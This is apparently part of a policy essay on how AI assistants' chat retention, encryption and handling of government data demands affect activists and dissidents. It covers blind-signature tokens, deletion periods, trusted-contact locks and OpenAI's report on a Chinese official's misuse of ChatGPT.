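Suspicion also harms activist groups. IBTimes UK's *We Know Everything* cites the Russian journalist Andrei Soldatov's point that Moscow benefits even when activists catch an informant, because the activists then trust one another less. A group that treats every volunteer as a possible spy causes some of this loss of trust itself.

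### Limits of the calculation

The formula can justify almost any harm if the assistant saves enough hours. A leak of the testimony would do twice as much damage as a leak of the donor report, but the testimony has a higher break-even risk because the assistant saves more time on it. If there were 400 interviews and the assistant saved 600 hours, a temporary chat would pass the test even with the same five witnesses in the same danger.

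A group should therefore decide in advance which information it won't risk exposing to save time. That includes anything that could get someone tortured or killed, and Carlés's examples are a good start for the rest of the list. The rule can be that this information never leaves the group's encrypted devices.

The calculation also has to cover the whole time the log is kept. If the yearly risk stays the same, which it may not, a log kept for five years is about 60 times as likely to be exposed as one kept for a month. Kiryl, the Belarusian who sent photographs of military vehicles to the Hajun bot, deleted the chat from his phone, and investigators found no trace of it there. The bot's copy still held 37 messages, and a court sentenced him to four years in a penal settlement, according to Nasha Niva.

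The security forces had reached that copy through someone else's phone. Nasha Niva reports that they detained an activist who still had an unexpired invitation link to the bot from the start of the project. Kiryl could hardly have considered her phone when estimating his own risk. Reform.news' *Viasna Has Information On 234 Confirmed Convictions In The “Hajun Case”* reports that significantly more than 234 people were involved in the case.

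The law can change after an activist types a prompt. EUAA's *Criminal and administrative prosecution* reports that Belarus has prosecuted people for donations they made before the authorities classified the recipients as extremist. If a donor report names five partner groups that are legal today, the authorities could use it as a list of suspects in three years. The group should therefore base H on the worst law it can reasonably imagine being in force while the log exists, not only on current law.

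Al-Maskati applies the same caution to stored data. He would rather encrypt it and host it anywhere than store it unencrypted in a country with strong privacy laws, because those laws keep changing.

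## What providers could change

Al-Maskati can encrypt the files he stores because he holds the key, but an activist with an ordinary assistant account can't do the same with chats. The provider decides how long to keep them, whose key protects them and how to respond when a government asks for them. Providers could change all three, and some have begun to, mostly for banks and other large customers.

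### Use without an account

Google and SpaceXSI already let people use Gemini and Grok without logging in, so no email address, phone number or payment card links a chat to its author, although the user's IP address still can. A provider could reduce that risk by deleting IP addresses within hours, and could also promise not to train on signed-out chats.

Providers could allow anonymous use and still limit their computing bills by using blind signatures, which cryptographers have known since the 1980s. Huge bills are one of the usual objections to anonymous use, and the other is that banned users would come straight back. With blind signatures, the activist logs in once and collects, say, 50 tokens for the day, each good for one message. To make a token, his device picks a serial number n and a secret random number r, and sends the provider n × rᵉ, where e is part of the provider's public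 key. The provider raises this to its own secret power d and returns the result, which equals nᵈ × r. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large fixed number.) The device divides by r to get nᵈ, a valid signature on a number the provider has never seen. When the activist uses the token over a new connection, the provider can check that it is genuine and unused, but can't tell which account collected it.

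Apple uses blind signatures in Private Cloud Compute, the server system behind some AI features on its phones. Another company relays the requests, so Apple doesn't see the phone's internet address.

Tokens make bans harder. If somebody asks for help with a nerve agent, the provider can refuse to answer but doesn't know whose account to close. Tokens also don't protect people named in the prompt, such as a neighbour.

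### Temporary chats by default

Temporary chats protect only people who remember to open one. Making them the default would also protect activists who forget, and anyone who wanted to keep a chat could press a button. But most users like having a history, and the provider would lose training data and the memories that make its assistant feel familiar.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop program already stores conversations on the user's own computer unless the user chooses the cloud, though OpenAI's servers still have to process each prompt. This default suits someone who fears a demand to the provider for their data more than a raid. The article is about a feature that lets ChatGPT use a person's Apple messages, and it quotes a critic who calls cloud copies of such messages a potential "side door" around end-to-end encryption.

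### Thirty days of storage or one

The storage period sets how much a single demand can reach:

messages exposed = messages per day × days of storage

The table assumes 20 messages a day. The last column gives the chance that the provider would still have a particular message if one demand arrived at a random time in the year after it was sent.

| Storage period | Messages exposed | Chance of finding a given message |
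|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 0.3% |
| 3 days (Gemini's temporary chats) | 60 | 0.8% |
| 30 days | 600 | 8% |
| 18 months (Gemini's default) | About 11,000 | 100% |

Police usually start looking when a statement appears, which may be an hour after the activist asked an AI assistant for the English version. If they take four days to send a preservation request, a provider that deletes chats after three days will no longer have the chat, while one that keeps them for 30 days will. Quick deletion protects users less against a government that sends a new demand every week, and a court can order a provider to stop deleting chats, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

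The case for keeping chats longer is that some misuse can't be seen in any single message. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a check that reads each exchange and then discards it will miss them. Stolen customer logins are also hard to notice without comparing traffic over time. Anthropic gives this as its reason for the 30-day rule it introduced with Fable 5.

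Many business customers objected, particularly in regulated industries, and Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 of them. The customer keeps the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and warns the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage. The rollout was due to begin in autumn 2026, and in the meantime eligible organisations can use Anthropic's Fable models with no retention.

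OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated checks look for patterns across related exchanges, and the company receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Its staff can't read the text, even after a warning, unless the customer chooses to share it. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because American law requires OpenAI to report them.

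Neither system helps an activist with a personal account. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's version doesn't cover consumer plans and that zero retention never applied to them. The design also wouldn't suit every activist group. A group of five in Minsk, without a bank's lawyers and guards, would be holding a complete record of its prompts in an account that the police can force a member to open. An exile organisation in Berlin could use the design more safely.

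Such groups would be better off if the provider stored the logs but couldn't read them. OpenAI offers something close to this for some business customers, but its developer documentation excludes the encrypted logs from human review "unless required by applicable law", which may mean that a court could still get the text.

A provider could also delete ordinary chats after a day and keep only those that its checks flag. This would probably preserve much of the safety benefit, since few people's chats are flagged. But a chat in which a volunteer pastes forty accounts of police beatings may well be flagged, so the provider would also need to delete flagged chats soon after a reviewer clears them.

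### Separating chats from names

Google and Anthropic detach some chats from the account before reviewers see them, but the originals in the user's history stay linked to it. A provider could go further by storing each chat under its own random number and keeping the list of numbers only on the user's device. The user could still open old chats, but a thief or corrupt employee who copied the database would get the chats without the accounts they belong to.

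This would also hinder a government that started from a published text. Suppose it sent OpenAI the English statement and asked who had received it, as American agents did with the Sherlock Holmes prompt. OpenAI might find the chat, but it couldn't identify the user unless it had stored an internet address with the chat. The same change would also keep the chemistry teacher's chat about her quiz separate from the one about her sister's toast.

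Separating chats from users' identities would make it harder for the provider to help users who lose their device, or to ban anyone because of an old chat. It is also useless when the chat itself names people, as a draft about an arrest usually does.

### Encryption that the provider can't undo

Providers could use client-side encryption for stored chats, as Confer already does, so that the user's device holds the key. The assistant still has to read a prompt to answer it, but the provider doesn't need to be able to read it afterward. The provider keeps the encrypted chats so that the user can open them on another device, and has nothing readable to leak or hand over.

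For more than a year, OpenAI has talked about encrypting chats. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was "very serious" about encryption and would probably begin with temporary chats, but had no timeline (Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025)). That autumn, during its dispute with The New York Times, OpenAI put client-side encryption on its "long-term roadmap", which it said would help make users' chats inaccessible to anyone else, "even OpenAI". It does not appear to have launched the feature by early December 2026.

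Encrypting the chat history with a key the user holds protects chats that are already stored. A court could still order the provider to copy new chats while the model processes them, unless the model also runs in a sealed part of the server. Users who lose their key can no longer read their history, and an agent that works overnight needs the key while its owner is asleep.

The plan also includes safety monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with encryption. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to build fully automated detection systems, with threats to life and other serious cases going to a small, highly vetted team. For the team to read a chat that OpenAI can't open, a program must first send them a readable copy. Access Now thinks this sounds very much like client-side scanning, in which software searches material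 on a person's own device before it is encrypted. It objects that such scanning gives attackers another way in, and that the list of things to search for tends to grow.

### Deletion from another phone

If police take an unlocked phone, a colleague may be able to log in elsewhere and delete the chats, but he needs to know the password and find the right menu while the police are reading them. A provider could give each user an emergency link that signs out every device at once. It could also let the user name two friends who must both agree before the link works, so that an angry ex-partner can't use it alone.

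Fast deletion also has to be fast on the servers, or a preservation request can still catch the chat.

Deleting chats after an arrest can be a crime, so locking them is safer. Providers could give an activist's trusted contact an emergency link that closes the account to everyone for 60 days, after which the activist or his lawyer decides what to do with it. An expiry date that the activist chose months earlier is safer still, because it was set before anyone had reason to investigate him. Police may still treat a locked account as obstruction and press him to reopen it. None of the big assistants appears to offer a trusted-contact lock like this.

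### An opt-in mode for people at high risk

A provider could put its protective settings behind one switch, since few activists will find six separate settings on the night of an arrest. Apple did this on the iPhone in 2022 with Lockdown Mode, which turns off features that spyware often exploits. In an assistant, the switch could make every chat temporary and delete it after a day. It could also turn off memory, training and share links, and require a separate passcode to view any history. Users would lose convenience, and the provider would have to maintain and test a second version of its product.

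Secret police could use a list of people who have turned on a mode for dissidents to identify them. The mode therefore needs a dull name, no application form and many ordinary users. Suppose 500 dissidents in a country use it. If nobody else does, everyone on the list is a dissident. If 1% of the assistant's two million users there turn it on, including those 500, the list has 20,000 names and only one in 40 is a dissident's. Providers could attract more users by telling journalists, doctors and people hiding from violent partners about the mode.

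### A warning before the name is sent

A warning could have stopped the activist from pasting the neighbour's name. It has to appear before the text leaves his device, because after that the provider has the name. A free model from OpenAI could do part of this. AiNews' *OpenAI Privacy Filter Redacts Personal Data Before AI Processing* describes the open-weight model, which finds and masks details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. It was designed for companies' documents, but a provider could put the same kind of check in its app and ask the user, "Does the assistant need this name?"

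An automatic warning about identifying details would catch "Nina Sorel" but probably miss "the only dentist who visits the prison", the kind of clue that identified many of Wen and Li's speakers. A user who sees no warning may conclude that the text is safe, so the app should say that it checks only for obvious details. It should also keep no record of what it found, since a log of masked names would be worse than no warning. People stop reading warnings that appear on every second message, so a reasonable version would warn the user once per chat, and only when a name appears near words such as "witness" or "arrested".

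### What a police official told ChatGPT

All these changes would also hide the people who hunt dissidents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a ChatGPT account linked to someone in Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

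Other reports submitted for polishing described "cyber special operations" against the Communist Party's critics in China and abroad, with 300 operators in one province alone and more than 100 tactics. Operators had spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and had published the personal details of more than 20 dissidents on a website. They had posed as American immigration officials to warn someone in the United States that their public statements broke the law, and had sent a social media company forged papers from a county court. Inside China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, photographed them and passed the pictures off as authentic.

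OpenAI could not confirm all of this, since an official writing for superiors may exaggerate. But it searched the internet and found matches for much of what the reports described. A rare Japanese hashtag from the Takaichi report appeared on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. An X account calling itself the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" had posted an obituary in August 2023, when Voice of America's Chinese service found the rumour spreading. OpenAI closed the user's account and published its findings.

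If OpenAI had been unable to read its users' logs, it could not have reported on China's campaign against dissidents abroad in this detail. That would have been a loss to dissidents, because outsiders seldom see such a campaign from within. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) explains that technology companies reveal so little that it is often hard to tell whether a government used AI against exiles at all. An exile who has read OpenAI's report knows that a threatening call from a supposed immigration officer may come from a police station in China. She can also show the report to her local police, who may have thought she was imagining things. A *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, written from the dissidents' side, said the report confirmed what they had experienced for years.

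Readable chat logs have led to other such discoveries. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned users who had asked who was behind a petition in Mongolia and who funded an X account critical of Beijing. Another banned user, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" Uyghurs. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, the dissident known as Teacher Li. There is no public case of a government using a dissident's chat log, so in the documented cases alone, readable logs have so far helped dissidents more than they have hurt them.

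That comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI publishes its successes and secret police don't. But it is still the best argument against encrypting everything, and privacy advocates should have an answer to it.

### How much unreadable logs would lose

A model can refuse a harmful request without the provider storing the chat. ChatGPT refused to help with the Takaichi plan and with personal attacks on Teacher Li as it processed the requests, and would have done so even if the chats had been encrypted immediately afterward. OpenAI needed the stored text only for its investigation.

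The refusal didn't stop the campaign either. The official's reports mentioned locally run models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and OpenAI concluded that the Takaichi operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT. It found no sign that its models had produced the campaign's posts. No American company can see prompts to a model on a police force's own computers, however long it keeps its logs, and a force that has read about this case will presumably enter fewer reports into ChatGPT. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* notes that the evidence came from a single account, but one careless user was enough to expose the campaign, and others will make the same mistake.

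Automated checks could keep some of the benefit if they ran before the chat was encrypted and reported only the suspected type of misuse to the provider. OpenAI might then have learned that one account was probably running a covert influence campaign, and closed it. But it wouldn't have had the hashtag, the obituary or the targets' names, so it couldn't have warned anyone.

Such checks would also flag many innocent people. Suppose 100 of an assistant's ten million accounts belong to operators like this one. A check that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000 would produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Dissidents would be overrepresented among the false ones, because a researcher who asks for a summary of a leaked police report pastes in the same words as the officer who wrote it. A human reader could tell them apart, but if the provider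 can't read the chat, the researcher has to appeal by handing over the text that encryption was meant to protect. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals among the unsolved problems of these systems in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, along with software updates and the question of whom the user has to trust.

The greater danger is that a government will want to choose what the check looks for. Software that can recognise a covert campaign can also recognise a petition, and it would report accounts rather than texts. Police want the accounts, so Access Now's fear that the list will grow is reasonable. A provider could make it difficult to add categories secretly by publishing the categories and the program, and by letting each user's app verify that the server runs the published version. A state that controls the provider could still openly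 order a new version.

Providers can also limit accounts without reading any messages, by capping messages per hour or the number of accounts that share a card. That would slow down a content farm such as the one OpenAI linked to the Russian channel Rybar, whose operator generated tweets in batches and had them posted from several accounts. These limits wouldn't have affected the Chinese official, who was one person editing periodic reports.

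A sensible compromise is to treat saved and temporary chats differently. Saved chats could stay readable for long enough to investigate misuse. In the Takaichi case, about two weeks passed between the plan and the status report, so keeping chats readable for 30 days would have been enough to connect them. One day would have been too short, unless the refusal had led OpenAI to keep the first chat. Temporary chats could be unreadable from the start, with refusals and a short, published list of automated checks to limit misuse. Some operators would move to temporary chats, but they can already move to a local model, which an activist with only a cheap phone can't do.

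### Countries the assistants don't serve

A Chinese police official used ChatGPT even though it isn't available in China. Country blocks evidently don't keep out a government that wants to use the service, but they make access harder for dissidents, who have to rely on VPNs and resellers.

Sanctions law explains only some of these blocks. American sanctions on Iran are broad, but in September 2022, during the protests over Mahsa Amini's death in custody, the US Treasury widened a general licence for internet services there. The services listed in the licence include social media, video calls and automated translation. An assistant that translates seems close to these, but a company may still want written confirmation first, because the Treasury can fine it even for a violation it didn't know about. Sanctions on Russia and restrictions on China mostly concern particular people, companies,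 goods and services. They don't bar all American companies from serving ordinary users, so the blocks in those countries are largely the providers' own choice.

Providers have other reasons to stay away. Opening up in Russia or China could mean accepting local censorship and data storage rules. It could also give more help to users working for the Chinese state, and American politicians might question the decision. A provider that doesn't want to open fully could offer blocked countries a narrower service, for example text only, without an account, and with the most dangerous subjects excluded. It could also publish an address that works over Tor. At the very least, it could let people delete their chats and download their documents for 30 days after it bans them for their location. This would cost very little and would let activists remove chats that the company would otherwise still hold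 after locking them out.

### Answering governments

Providers could also limit which foreign demands for user data they accept. OpenAI's policy allows it to disclose data on a foreign court's order alone "in some cases". It could drop that clause for every country without an independent judiciary and require prosecutors there to use the treaty process. This would mainly protect names and login times, since American law probably already protects the content of chats. Police in a poor country with honest judges could still use the emergency procedure if they needed login times quickly to find a kidnapped child. OpenAI would have to decide which countries' courts are independent. To avoid that, it could instead ask whether the alleged act would be a crime in its own country, which would rule out demands over "false information about the police" but not those based on a made-up fraud charge.

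Only a person who reads the request and looks up the name can spot the fraud charge. OpenAI received 794 requests of all kinds in the first half of 2026. If a specialist spent four hours on each, the work would take about 3,200 hours, or roughly four people for six months, which is a trivial expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

Providers could also make user notice more useful. OpenAI promises notice in most cases, but doesn't commit to a particular number of days in advance. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, commits to at least ten days if it can reach the user and the law allows it. In *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice about government restrictions*, a summary of a discussion between companies and rights groups, Hilary Ross (2026) calls even ten days short for someone who doesn't know a lawyer or can't pay one. A provider could add a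 list of free legal help, and let users name a second contact abroad in case the police are reading their email.

Many demands for user data come with a secrecy order. OpenAI tells the user once such an order has expired, but this helps little if the order never expires. A provider could ask the court to set an end date for every order and challenge any that lack one. It would have to pay legal fees and would lose some goodwill. Ross reports that governments sometimes threaten a company with obstruction of justice charges for notifying a user even when no secrecy order exists, so a small provider may give in.

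OpenAI and Anthropic could also publish figures by country, as Google, which began reporting on government demands in 2010, already does. In a discussion Ross describes, rights groups asked for reports to also include which agency made each request, what legal power it used and how the company responded. Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani group, regularly uses such reports in court cases against officials who misuse their authority. Ross adds that current reports don't appear to cover attempts to change an AI model's training data or safety rules, such as a demand that an automated check look for petitions. If a country made only one request, an official could infer from the published figure that a particular user had been warned, so small numbers are better given as a range, such as one to five.

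The last protection is to keep data and staff out of the government's reach, which Yahoo failed to do in Shi Tao's case. A company that stays out of a country loses customers, and Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* mentions rules that make AI providers store user data locally. Distance isn't complete protection. Saudi Arabia recruited Twitter employees in the United States, and Harrison and Wisniak describe how governments put pressure on exiles through relatives who stayed behind. The same pressure would work on an engineer in Dublin with parents in Minsk. The provider should therefore require approval from a second person in another country before any employee can open a chat.

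### The existing standard, and who has joined

Companies can handle government demands using rules that the Global Network Initiative (GNI) has had for almost 20 years. Google applies GNI's principles to foreign demands. Members promise to protect users' privacy in every country where they operate, including when a government's demand conflicts with international human rights standards. GNI's brief explains how this applies to AI. A company should insist on proper paperwork, judge whether the demand is lawful and necessary, read it narrowly, and challenge it if it is disproportionate. It should also tell users how long it keeps their data, notify them of requests where it legally can, and bring the subject to its board.

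The Global Network Initiative's *2021/2022 Company Assessments* lists 11 companies whose conduct outside assessors examined, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Yahoo. Yahoo was by then a very different company from the one that had answered the Beijing State Security Bureau. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have joined the Initiative. Neither is in the membership news it published from March 2024 to November 2025 or in its announcements from September to mid-November 2026, though these sources don't cover every month. The newest company member is AppLogic Networks.

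Anthropic did join another industry body in 2025, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). GIFCT helps companies find and remove terrorist material. Joining it is worthwhile, but it deals with dangerous users rather than the dangerous governments that GNI focuses on.

Cost is unlikely to keep an AI company from joining the Global Network Initiative (GNI). According to *Join GNI*, fees depend on revenue, and a company can begin with a year as an observer for 30 per cent of the full price. Observers take part in the policy discussions but not in the accountability work, so a dissident would gain little from a company that remained an observer. The useful part of membership is the assessment, in which an outsider examines how the company handled actual government demands.
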